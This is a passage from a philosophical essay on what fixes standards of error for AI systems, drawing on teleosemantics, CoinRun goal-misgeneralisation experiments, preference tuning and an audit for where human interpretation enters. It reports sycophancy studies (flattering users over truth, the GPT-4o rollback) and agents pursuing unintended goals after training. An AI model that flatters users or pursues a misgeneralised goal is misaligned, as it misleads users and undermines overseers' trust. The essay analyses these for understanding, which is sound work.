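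Williams uses training history to decide between these tasks. Pre-training doesn't penalise falsehood as such, so it gives a model the task of prediction. Preference tuning can select against an answer because it is false, so a tuned model can acquire the task of answering truly. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar line in a thought experiment they call Lucky Pre-Training. Two models have the same weights, but one went through pre-training and tuning, while the other reached those weights by pre-training alone, through an extraordinary coincidence. They hold that the second model lacks any content that the first got from tuning. If we put these two models in Williams's story, both answer "Warsaw" after the capital moves, but the tuned one may be wrong and the other right, because their training may have given them different tasks.

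A pre-trained model could still represent real capitals as a step towards predicting words. To predict a sentence by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capital and then adjust. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model does this. In many texts, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, so the word statistics would differ from the facts. A researcher could adjust a model's internal structure to match the facts more closely, then the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more. For a pre-trained model, performance has to be measured by the probability it gives to the words people actually write, and for a model tuned for truth, by the number of true answers.

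Yida Chen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one in 2023. They used probes to find the directions in two language models that correspond to latitude and longitude, then pushed the activity for a city towards or away from its real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models had only been through pre-training, so correct geography was the wrong measure of success. The experiment also didn't test whether disrupting the match with word statistics would have reduced accuracy just as much.

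### A borrowed connection to the world

On a more sceptical view, training gives networks functions, but representing the world is not one of them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that states in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, the patterns of which words appear together. Tuning then shifts these states towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and in ratings of answers. By this standard, a tuned model that answers "Warsaw" after the secret move is correct, because its answer matches what people believe.

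One reply is that the frog's history has the same structure. Selection worked through patterns of light on the frog's retina, yet nobody concludes from this alone that its states represent light. But one difference favours the sceptic. Ancestral frogs that snapped at pellets went hungry, so the difference between flies and things that looked like flies affected selection. If everyone who writes the text and rates the answers shares a false belief, training doesn't penalise a model for repeating it. The sceptical reading therefore looks strongest for errors that people share, and weaker where developers check answers against something other than opinion, for example by running a program the model has written. The paper also argues that a system can have some competence with the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world, so its conclusion about content is not meant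 to show that language models understand nothing.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (written in 2026 for a journal issue dated 2023), also grants that training involves selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog's detector has to help that frog catch flies, and the same frog goes hungry if the detector is bad. In preference tuning, by contrast, the model produces text and the rater supplies the connection to the world. The rater has dealt with fire, compares the model's sentence about fire with what she knows, and passes on only her judgement of the sentence. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from her. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly claims that language models are open to truths about the world only through the people who provide their text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort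 those truths.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. There, "outside" comes to mean a place where they would die without a suit, and the meaning of "heavy" changes with the weaker gravity. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air, and it won't change until it trains on text from people who have lived on Mars. A frog's fly detector, by contrast, responds to the fly in front of it and stops when the fly leaves.

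The Mars case doesn't show that the model's states lack content. The advice to step outside could be the same kind of error as the frog's snap at a pellet, which Millikan and Papineau count as misrepresentation. Nor does content always require a present connection. Someone who learned years ago that Warsaw is the capital of Poland has a belief about Warsaw, even though nothing in her head changes when the city does. Cojocariu answers that people have a more basic connection to the world, built through encounters that matter to them before they learn to speak. This makes his argument partly a version of the ownership test. Coelho Mollo and Millière require less. For them, a borrowed connection can be enough, as it is when people learn about uranium from others.

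But a historical account does have to show where "borrowed" content comes from. If a model's states get their content from tuning, the evidence for that content includes what the raters knew and attended to. A rater who has never seen a fire, or who rewards a sentence because it sounds fluent, may provide no link between the model's states and fire.

Training a model on images doesn't remove the problem. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its training selected for anything beyond good matches. They are more optimistic about recent robotics systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's body and movements. If the training only copies movements that people demonstrated, the connection between a good movement and its result still comes from those people. If training instead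 rewards a robot for getting a cup into the sink, an internal state that misrepresents the cup's location will tend to lower the reward, even when every rater would have made the same mistake.

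## Choosing between standards that fit the same history

Suppose a program trains a robot to put cups in a sink, and every cup in training is red. States that track cups and states that track red things would earn the same rewards. If the robot later leaves a blue cup on the table, the training history doesn't seem to determine whether it has made an error.

The same difficulty arises for any two properties, F and G, that were either both present or both absent on every occasion that affected selection. A state that responds to F and a state that responds to G would have occurred on the same occasions, led to the same acts and received the same feedback, so the facts about which states survived fit selection for F and selection for G equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a similar ambiguity for goals. A training environment is ambiguous between two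 objectives if the two have the same best policies in all the conditions that training covers. According to a lemma in the paper, training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective once conditions change. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a policy alone fits any reward function, but here the ambiguity remains even though anyone can read the reward function.

### The disjunction problem and its relatives

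Fodor argued that if Joan's "cat" state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox". This is known as the disjunction problem. Selected functions seem to solve it, because selection can favour a detector for responding to cats and not for responding to foxes. Fodor replied that the problem returns whenever two properties always occur together where selection takes place. For example, the robot's detector could have the function of detecting cups, red things, or things that are either cups or red.

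The robot's training also leaves it ambiguous whether its state represents cups or the light reaching its camera. The robot responds to cups by responding to that light, so training favoured both responses. Human perception raises the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object and not a stream of light, or she wouldn't try to sit on it. Adding a sense of touch to the robot doesn't remove the ambiguity, because its state could then represent "this pattern of light or that pressure on the gripper".

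The candidates can also be equally distant but differ in how specific they are, as "object", "cup" and "red cup" do. A test for one kind of ambiguity may be useless for the other. Showing the robot a photograph of a red cup tests whether it responds to the cup or to the light the cup reflects, but not whether the colour matters. A blue cup would test that, but the robot could still be responding to either a cup or a pattern of light.

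Some ambiguity remains even when properties don't always occur together. Neander imagined antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where richer pasture keeps them healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so each could be its function. The robot's behaviour has a similar chain of effects: the gripper closes, the cup rises, the cup reaches the sink and the reward arrives.

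### The coin at the end of the level

The AI experiment closest to the case of the red cups uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The network got a reward of 10 only for touching the coin, which also ended the level. A program generated 100,000 different training levels, but it always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

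They then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random between ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall,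 with the coin behind the agent.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue a moved coin, and larger shares increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, and the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

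Two per cent isn't a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a rival goal called for different behaviour. In two of the games, standard training produced agents that pursued the rival goal until this share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

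Training may not teach the right goal if only a small share of levels separate it from the wrong one. If the best possible score in each level is 1, and 2 per cent of levels separate the goals, an agent that plays perfectly elsewhere and scores nothing in those levels averages 0.98. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not which of the nearly optimal policies a network tends to learn.

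They also tried training methods where a second program picks the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores a moved piece of cheese, it gets more levels with moved cheese. The strongest version, which could calculate the best score exactly, worked at every nonzero share of separating levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. So the proportion of separating cases in the training data doesn't reliably measure how much they shaped a network. An auditor also needs to know how often training used those cases and how much they changed the weights.

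### Evidence from inside the agents

Running past the coin didn't show whether the CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The network also has a part called the critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and adding a coin to the picture made no discernible difference. So the same training run gave the two parts different targets, neither of which was the coin.

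Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin in the agent's internal activity. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should ask an expert player for help. When this program received the screen image, it requested help 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal features, it requested help 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the features may contain a weak representation of the coin that was less useful to the program than information about ledges. A probe trained to locate the coin would test the claim more directly.

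Powers's test for a controlled variable gives a fairly clear result for this agent. Moving the coin hardly changes the agent's path, so the agent isn't controlling its distance from the coin. If an obstacle blocks its way, it jumps over and continues to the right. By this standard, it makes no error when it jumps over a coin, but it does when it gets stuck.

The training history supports a different verdict. The agent got a reward only for touching the coin, so training kept its habits because they led to coins. Going right was only a means of reaching the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still goes right but fails to do what training selected the whole policy for. An engineer could accept both verdicts, as long as she says which standard she is using when she reports an error.

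Agents can also develop different goals under the same training procedure. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, apparently preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either colour channel alone. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and many others preferred the line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the particular mazes. Many of the agents seem to have relied on a single colour channel, a property that an experimenter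 who considered only "yellow" and "line" would have missed.

A network's selection history includes which of its weights grew because they helped, as well as the examples it saw. History may therefore still determine the standard, even though these agents saw the same examples and went for different objects. Training may have strengthened a response to red in one agent and a response to green in another. A log of the training data doesn't record this, but saved copies of the weights might.

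The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, agents often still favoured features of their first target, even if the second target lacked them. If only recent selection confers functions, this preference might be a leftover, like the wings that became a penguin's flippers. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour in these mazes, so the preference for colour in Langosco and colleagues' maze isn't a general rule.

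An agent may not have a single goal to identify. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents and finds that it pursues several goals depending on the context. A few features of a maze were enough to predict whether the agent would go to the wrong place.

### Truth, confidence and approval

In CoinRun, everyone knows what earned the reward. Preference tuning is harder because the reward depends on people's judgements. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs, they prefer a true, confident answer to a false, hesitant one. In the other 10, they prefer a false, confident answer to a true, hesitant one. Truth predicts 90 of the preferences, and confidence predicts all 100. Approval also predicts all 100, because a preference is the raters' approval.

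Tuning did not necessarily select for confidence alone. Suppose a toy model gives an answer t points for being true and c points for being confident. The difference between two answers' scores is the margin m in the loss from the previous section, with b = 1. This margin is t + c in the 90 pairs and c − t in the 10. At the start, t and c are both 0, and every pair pulls on each of them with a strength of 0.5. All 100 pairs pull c upwards, for a total of 50. Ninety pull t upwards and ten pull it downwards, for a net total of 40. Training therefore begins by increasing both t and c.

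As training continues, c keeps growing, while t levels off near 1.1 (half the natural logarithm of 9). The model then prefers a true answer to an equally confident false one with a probability of about 0.75, but it nearly always prefers a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Tuning has selected for both properties, and when they conflict, the one that predicted more preferences determines the model's choice. A real network has far more than two adjustable numbers, but its training doesn't require it to track only one property either.

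Approval isn't a rival to truth and confidence in the same sense. Everything that tuning strengthens, it strengthens because raters approved, just as everything that natural selection favours helped animals to leave descendants. Saying that a state was selected for approval doesn't explain how the state won approval. But a model could also acquire a state that tracks what a particular rater wants to hear, and that would be a real rival to a state that tracks the truth. Developers could separate the candidates with further comparisons:

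| Added comparison | Favoured by truth | Favoured by confidence | Favoured by agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hesitant truth and a confident falsehood, on a matter where the rater has no opinion | The truth | The falsehood | Neither |
| A truth and a falsehood, equally confident, where the rater has no opinion | The truth | Neither | Neither |
| A truth the rater disbelieves and a falsehood she believes, equally confident | The truth | Neither | The falsehood |

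Testing a finished model on these pairs shows what it is already disposed to prefer, but training on them changes its history. Suppose developers add 10 pairs in which a careful rater prefers a hesitant truth to a confident falsehood. Truth and confidence then each predict 100 of the 110 preferences. If developers add 30 such pairs instead, truth predicts 120 of the 130 preferences and confidence still predicts 100, and the toy model chooses the hesitant truth with a probability of 0.75. In CoinRun, a small share of altered levels had a large effect partly because no level had rewarded the agent for missing the coin. In this example, 10 of the original pairs rewarded falsehood, so the new pairs have to outweigh them.

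Real raters sometimes reward the wrong answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

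Measuring sycophancy requires cases in which the answer that agrees with the user is not the true one. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asked three language models mathematical and medical questions and then challenged their answers. They classed the models' behaviour as sycophantic in 58 per cent of cases, but the model changed to a correct answer in 44 per cent of cases and to a wrong one in only 15 per cent. A model that tracks the truth might also correct a wrong answer after a good objection, so the changes to wrong answers are much better evidence of selection for agreement. Even those changes show only a present disposition, which may have a cause other than a history of pleasing raters.

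### Rules for separating the candidates

Theories of content offer several ways to choose between properties that fit the same history. Under Millikan's rule, a state's content is the condition its consumer needed in order to do its job. That alone would include too much, since a frog needs oxygen to catch flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement, credited to Shea and Bergman, that counts a condition only if it accompanies that state in particular. Oxygen is present whether or not the frog's signal occurs, so the signal isn't about oxygen.

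Under this refinement, none of the CoinRun agent's internal states would mean that there is a coin to the right. In training, the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, whatever state the agent was in, so it was a background condition like the oxygen. When the agent runs past a moved coin, it fails to do what its policy was selected for, but it doesn't misrepresent anything.

The rule is harder to apply to the preference example. The success of a state that triggers confident wording depended on whatever made the raters approve. If they looked up the facts in the 90 pairs and couldn't in the other 10, truth explains much of the approval. If they only noticed the tone, confidence explains it. The 100 recorded preferences are the same in both cases, so applying the rule requires finding out how the raters reached their judgements.

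On Neander's rule, a state's content depends on what its producer could respond to. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin, training can't have selected its states for responding to coins. The rule also allows two of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents to have states with different contents, because one responded to red and the other to green. But the rule is hard to extend beyond perception. Millikan objects that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow, and next year's election can't cause a language model's forecast of it either. Neander offers her rule only for perceptual states, so this objection identifies a gap in her theory without refuting it.

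Shea looks for the relations that best explain a system's success. In CoinRun, the explanation of the reward has to mention the coin, because the game checks whether the character has touched it, and reaching the wall earns nothing. But the best explanation isn't always the one that covers the most cases. In the preference example, confidence and "seemed true to the rater" both fit all 100 preferences. If the raters were trying to find the truth and a confident tone fooled them ten times, "seemed true to the rater" is the better explanation, although we couldn't tell this from the record of preferences.

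Manolo Martínez suggests that a state represents the natural kind that explains why several properties occur together. This works for flies, whose size, colour and movement have a common biological cause. It helps much less with training data, where coins and right-hand walls may occur together only because a programmer put them together.

Another option is to ask what training would have favoured if the properties had not occurred together. This is nearly impossible to test for ancestral frogs, but a developer can keep the training program, move the coin and run it again. Langosco and colleagues' results with moved coins suggest that training would then have favoured pursuing the coin. But the answer depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the same raters judged more pairs in the same way, they would probably go on choosing confident falsehoods, although they might choose the truth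 if they had an encyclopedia and an hour for each pair. Rerunning the training can show what the reward depended on, but not what the original agent's states represented. It also can't give that agent a response to coins if the agent never acquired one.

For CoinRun, these rules conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Counterfactual selection and the explanation of success identify what training selected the policy to bring about, which is contact with the coin. The consumer's needs and the producer's sensitivity identify what the agent's states are about, which is probably ledges, monsters and the way to the right. This division doesn't help much with the preference example, because it is unclear what the raters were rewarding.

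### Are these choices really natural?

Critics of teleosemantics object that such rules are ad hoc. Many conditions contributed to every past success, usually far more than a state is supposed to be about, so a theorist has to favour some and ignore the rest. If the only reason to choose the fly over the oxygen is that everybody expected the answer "fly", then the content was determined by the theorist rather than by natural selection.

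The best reply to the charge that each rule is ad hoc is that the rules are general, and someone can state them before knowing what they imply about a new case. The refinement of Millikan's rule seems to imply that the CoinRun agent has no state about the coin, but nobody devised it to show that. Each rule also has its own rationale. Neander wants contents that vision science can use, whereas Papineau wants contents that explain why actions succeed. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't show which rule to use. Anyone assessing an AI system should at least choose a rule before looking at the disputed outputs, or they could pick the one that gives the error rate they prefer.

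*The normativity problem* raises a deeper objection, that theorists can specify functions precisely enough to allow for misrepresentation only by tacitly relying on human normative practices, above all the practice of giving people's beliefs and desires as reasons for what they do. On this view, correctness exists only within such practices, and evolution can explain how they arose but can't supply the norms directly.

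Some defences of teleosemantics seem to fit this description. Carolyn Price supports Millikan's reading of the kimu, the imaginary creatures whose liking for red keeps them away from predators. She argues that a desire to avoid predators is a better reason to climb a hill than a desire to see red. She is appealing to what would make the climb reasonable, and a person might have to judge which reason is better.

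A naturalist can reply that how theorists find a rule needn't be part of what makes its verdicts true. People might first notice the difference between hearts that pump and hearts that don't because they care about their health, but the difference doesn't depend on their caring. The test for an interpreter applies here too. If everyone stopped giving reasons tomorrow, it would still be true that touching the coin earned the reward in CoinRun and that the critic's estimates didn't depend on whether a coin was there.

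This reply defends the facts that each rule picks out, but is less successful at showing that one of them is the standard of correctness. Neander's rule and Millikan's can both pick out real features of the same history yet imply different answers about whether a state is false. If nothing in nature favours one rule, people may have to choose between them based on their reasons for wanting a concept of error.

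## Checking where human judgement enters

People affect what counts as an error for a machine when they choose a theory of content, but also when they decide where the system begins and ends, what data to train it on, when to stop training and what to use it for. These decisions don't automatically refute a claim that a standard doesn't depend on interpreters. The people who made them may only have helped to cause the standard, or may be the people training selected the system to please. Testing such a claim therefore requires examining each decision separately.

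### An audit in five steps

1. State the claim in full. It should name the system, the output, the verdict on that output, and the fact that supposedly makes the verdict true.
2. List every point at which a person chose something. For most AI systems the list will include the system's boundary, the data, the loss or reward, the raters, the stopping point and the use.
3. For each choice, imagine that the person understood it differently while the machine, its physical history and its surroundings stayed the same. If the verdict changes, that person is an interpreter.
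4. If the verdict stays the same, check whether the standard refers to the person's responses, as "an answer this rater would approve of" does. If it does, the person is a target. If it doesn't, the person is at most a cause.
5. Wherever there is an interpreter, look for a natural fact that could do the same job. If there isn't one, restate the claim so that it names the interpreter.

The result of the third step can depend on when the person's understanding changes. Suppose an engineer intends to build an adding machine, and her intention gives the machine its function. If she decides years later that the machine is meant to give only the last digit of a sum, 5 is still the wrong answer to 57 + 68. But if she had intended that from the start, and had built an identical device in the same way, 5 would have been right. An auditor should therefore test both a later change of mind and a different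 original intention. A standard that survives only the first test still depends on someone's interpretation, although nobody has to keep interpreting the machine.

### A thermostat, a Go program and a chatbot

The table applies these steps to three systems. The thermostat controls the heater whose sensor reads 2 degrees too high. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. The chatbot is a preference-tuned language model.

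| Choice | Thermostat | AlphaGo Zero | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Interpreter, if including the designers changes the verdict | Cause, because training treated the network and its search program differently | Interpreter, if the verdict depends on whether a search tool counts as part of the system |
| Data | None | Cause: people chose the rules of the game | Cause: people wrote and selected the text |
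| Reference value, reward or loss | Cause for the dial's position; interpreter for what "20" stands for | Cause | Cause |
| Raters | None | None | Cause, and perhaps target; interpreter if the verdict depends on what they meant to reward |
| Stopping point | Cause: the last adjustment at the factory | Cause | Cause; interpreter if the developer's idea of "good enough" defines success |
| Use | Interpreter, if the occupants' comfort is the standard | Interpreter, if a tournament's rules are the standard | Interpreter, if the deployer's purpose is the standard |

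When it is 5 degrees outside, the faulty heater keeps the room at 16.7 degrees, and the sensor reads 18.7. The comparator registers the gap between that reading and the reference value whatever anybody thinks, so the claim that the loop has an error of 1.3 depends on human interpretation only for the choice of degrees as the unit. The claim that the room is 3.3 degrees too cold also depends on somebody taking the "20" on the dial to mean the temperature of the room, so Taylor's complaint about tacit human purposes is a fair objection to this second claim.

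AlphaGo Zero does better. A program scored each finished game, giving the winner 1 and the loser −1. If everyone at DeepMind came to believe that the object of Go was to lose, training would still have strengthened the moves that led to a score of 1. The auditor also doesn't have to choose whether to draw the system's boundary around the network or the whole program. During a game, AlphaGo Zero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, and the network may favour a bad move that the search then rejects. In that case the network made an error and the whole program didn't, because training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search would end up favouring.

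Using the program brings an interpreter back in. White moves second in Go and gets extra points as compensation, 7.5 of them in the games AlphaGo Zero trained on. Playing White, it could let Black finish 7 points ahead on the board and still win by half a point. In tournaments that give White only 6.5 points, it would lose the same game by half a point. Judged by its training history, it would still have played correctly. The tournament's rules become the program's standard only if someone's decision to enter the program in the tournament makes them so.

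The chatbot's raters are the hardest to classify. Suppose an auditor says that a confident falsehood is an error for the chatbot because the raters were trying to reward truth. This verdict would change if the raters had clicked on the same answers while trying to reward charm, so the raters are interpreters. The fifth step may help, because any fact-checking the raters did is part of the training history, and the auditor can cite it without citing what the raters meant.

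Training can also select for the opposite of what everyone involved intended. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the reward while they were tuning the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write almost nothing else. If the training history sets the standard, an explicit answer from this model was a success, and anyone who calls it an error is using the developers' intentions as the standard instead.

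### Intentions as the right source

Many philosophers would see nothing wrong with that. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several proposed sources of an artefact's function, including its designers' intentions, its users' practices, its causal role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. The first two make people the source of the standard, which fits how engineers usually talk about bugs.

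In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system can pursue goals and even set some for itself, but that these are sub-goals of something people wanted. Her example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. When it gets ambiguous information, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and suggests that the patient seek help. Popa says that the workings of the software can't explain by themselves why this makes sense. It makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The same overestimate would be an error in software that a health service used to count at-risk patients.

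Popa contrasts such systems with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction don't come from anyone's research programme. She argues that even artificial organisms that could reproduce would do so to serve their makers' goals, since scientists might find reproduction cheaper than building each generation from scratch. But this shows only where the goals came from, and a person can give a machine a goal without continuing to interpret that goal. Popa's main concern is moral responsibility, which may depend on a goal's origin. If designers train software to overestimate risk, they are responsible for the result even if the software's standard of correctness no longer depends on what they think.

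### Deployment functions

Views that rely on intentions have trouble with the parts of a neural network. A watchmaker knows what each gear is for, but nobody designs a network part by part. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even full access to the learning process doesn't remove the difficulty. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, reports Hurshman's argument in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

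The conference paper rejects this conclusion and proposes what it calls deployment functions, at two levels:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if agents design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. Its components can also have functions without anyone having beliefs about them. The paper compares them to the minerals in ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of these minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about the structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals contribute to that by forming the structures,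 so the paper counts forming them as the minerals' function.

This seems a good answer to Hurshman. If a component could have a function only once engineers understood it, a researcher could give part of a network a function just by discovering what that part did, without changing the network or its use. It is more natural to say that she discovered a function the part already had.

The definition has a problem with breakdowns, though. According to the paper, a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution to what the system is supposed to do, and it misrepresents if its function was to carry information and it fails to do so. But a component that has stopped contributing doesn't meet the definition's condition for having a function, just as a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping on Cummins's account. The standard for malfunction therefore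 has to come from the word "characteristic", which might refer to what the component did before it failed, or to what the same component does in other copies of the model. Both are reasonable standards, but the first relies on history again, and the second can't detect a fault that every copy shares.

A component's present use can also differ from its role in training. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Suppose a bank runs its customers' emails through this network and uses the unit to find people who are about to close their accounts. One month, 100 customers write before leaving. Eighty complain and 20 send cheerful farewells, and the unit registers the tone of every email correctly. The unit has made no errors if its standard comes from training,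 but it has misrepresented 20 customers if the bank has given it the function of carrying information about who is leaving.

The definition of deployment functions doesn't clearly support either count. The unit helps the bank find departing customers *by* tracking the tone of their emails, since unhappy customers leave more often. If tracking tone is its function, the unit was right about all 100 customers and only the bank's system as a whole missed 20. Theorists disagree about the frog's fly detector for the same reason, and replacing selected functions with deployment functions doesn't settle the question.

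The paper's main argument for deployment functions is that they fit interpretability research, which studies what the internal states of networks represent. These researchers want to predict failures and make models serve people better, so they care about how components contribute to the tasks people currently use a model for. The paper calls these concerns largely ahistorical, which is plausible for what counts as a failure but less plausible for why a failure happens. The bank would want to know why its system missed the 20 cheerful customers, and the best explanation is that training on reviews shaped the unit to track tone. An engineer who knew this history could have predicted the failure before any emails arrived.

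Deployment functions don't pass the audit, and aren't meant to, because they depend by definition on people's purposes. A system has such a function if agents design, deploy *or* use it to do something, so many people's purposes count. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, the chatbot apparently acquires the function of writing them, so when it refuses, it fails at his task and succeeds at its developer's. This isn't absurd, because a functional norm gives nobody a reason to commit fraud. But anyone who reports errors based on deployment functions has to specify whose deployment they mean.

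### The coin machine that moved to Panama

In an example devised by Dennett, the standard of correctness changes while the device stays the same. A drinks machine made in the United States accepts American quarters. It sometimes accepts a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight, and people naturally call that a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Vending machines can't distinguish American quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. In Panama the machine is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, so accepting an American quarter is now a mistake.

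Suppose customers insert 95 quarter-balboas and 5 American quarters, and the machine accepts all 100. It has made 5 errors by the Panamanian standard and 95 by the American one. Examining its mechanism would not show which number is right. Dennett adds a counter that records how many coins the machine has accepted and keeps running when the machine arrives in Panama. This memory doesn't seem to make accepting the first Panamanian coin a mistake.

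Dennett agrees with Millikan about that first coin. If the local owner of the drinks franchise picked the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the machine was already right to accept the coin. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and it gets its new function only once somebody puts it to use detecting quarter-balboas. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which treats law as a kind of artefact, similarly notes that even those who roughly equate an artefact's proper function with its design function accept that a new use can become the proper function over time.

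Two things changed when the machine moved to Panama, and an auditor should separate them. The franchise owner picked this machine over others and kept it running, which a theory of selected functions can treat as part of the machine's history. He also came to think of it as a detector of quarter-balboas. To test which change set the standard, suppose that a year later he comes to regard the machine as a detector of American quarters, but leaves it where it is and goes on emptying it and banking the coins as before. If accepting quarter-balboas now counts as an error, the standard depends on his interpretation. If it doesn't, the standard came from what he did. Developers often put an existing language model to a new use, and the same test applies to them. A company has selected a model for answering medical questions if it tested ten models on such questions and kept the best, but not if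 it only changed the description on its website.

### Human origin without a human interpreter

The owner's choice was still a human choice, and one might think that any function with a human origin must depend on human interpretation. Millikan's account of derived functions, which covers the chameleon's new shade of brown, suggests otherwise. An adding machine can derive its function from its designer's intention in the following way:

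1. Natural selection favoured people's ability to form plans because it helped them bring about what they planned.
2. An engineer's intention to build an adding machine therefore has the function of bringing about an adding machine.
3. The intention leads her to build the device, which derives the function of adding from it.
4. If she later forgets the device or changes her mind about it, the function remains, because the first three steps have already happened.

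Demski extends this chain to language models. Evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised the model. He thinks the usual distinction between original and derived meaning is the wrong way to describe the difference between a person's goals and a hammer's purpose. If all purposes come from natural selection, human purposes are derived too.

Dennett reaches this conclusion through a story about a person who wants to sleep until 2401. She builds a robot to carry the capsule she sleeps in, find energy and escape danger for four centuries. She can't supervise the robot, so it has to make its own plans. Philosophers who distinguish original from derived meaning would say that the robot's states derive all their meaning from her purposes. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, people are survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that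 if the robot's states have only derived meaning, so do ours.

A reader's comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes *original* meaning, which nothing else with meaning brought about, from *intrinsic* meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A machine's function could therefore be derived and still be intrinsic. Dennett would resist this, because he thinks that when two accounts of what natural selection designed a thing to do are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. But that is a claim about determinacy, and it needs a separate argument, since a long chain of derivation doesn't show that the resulting function is indeterminate.

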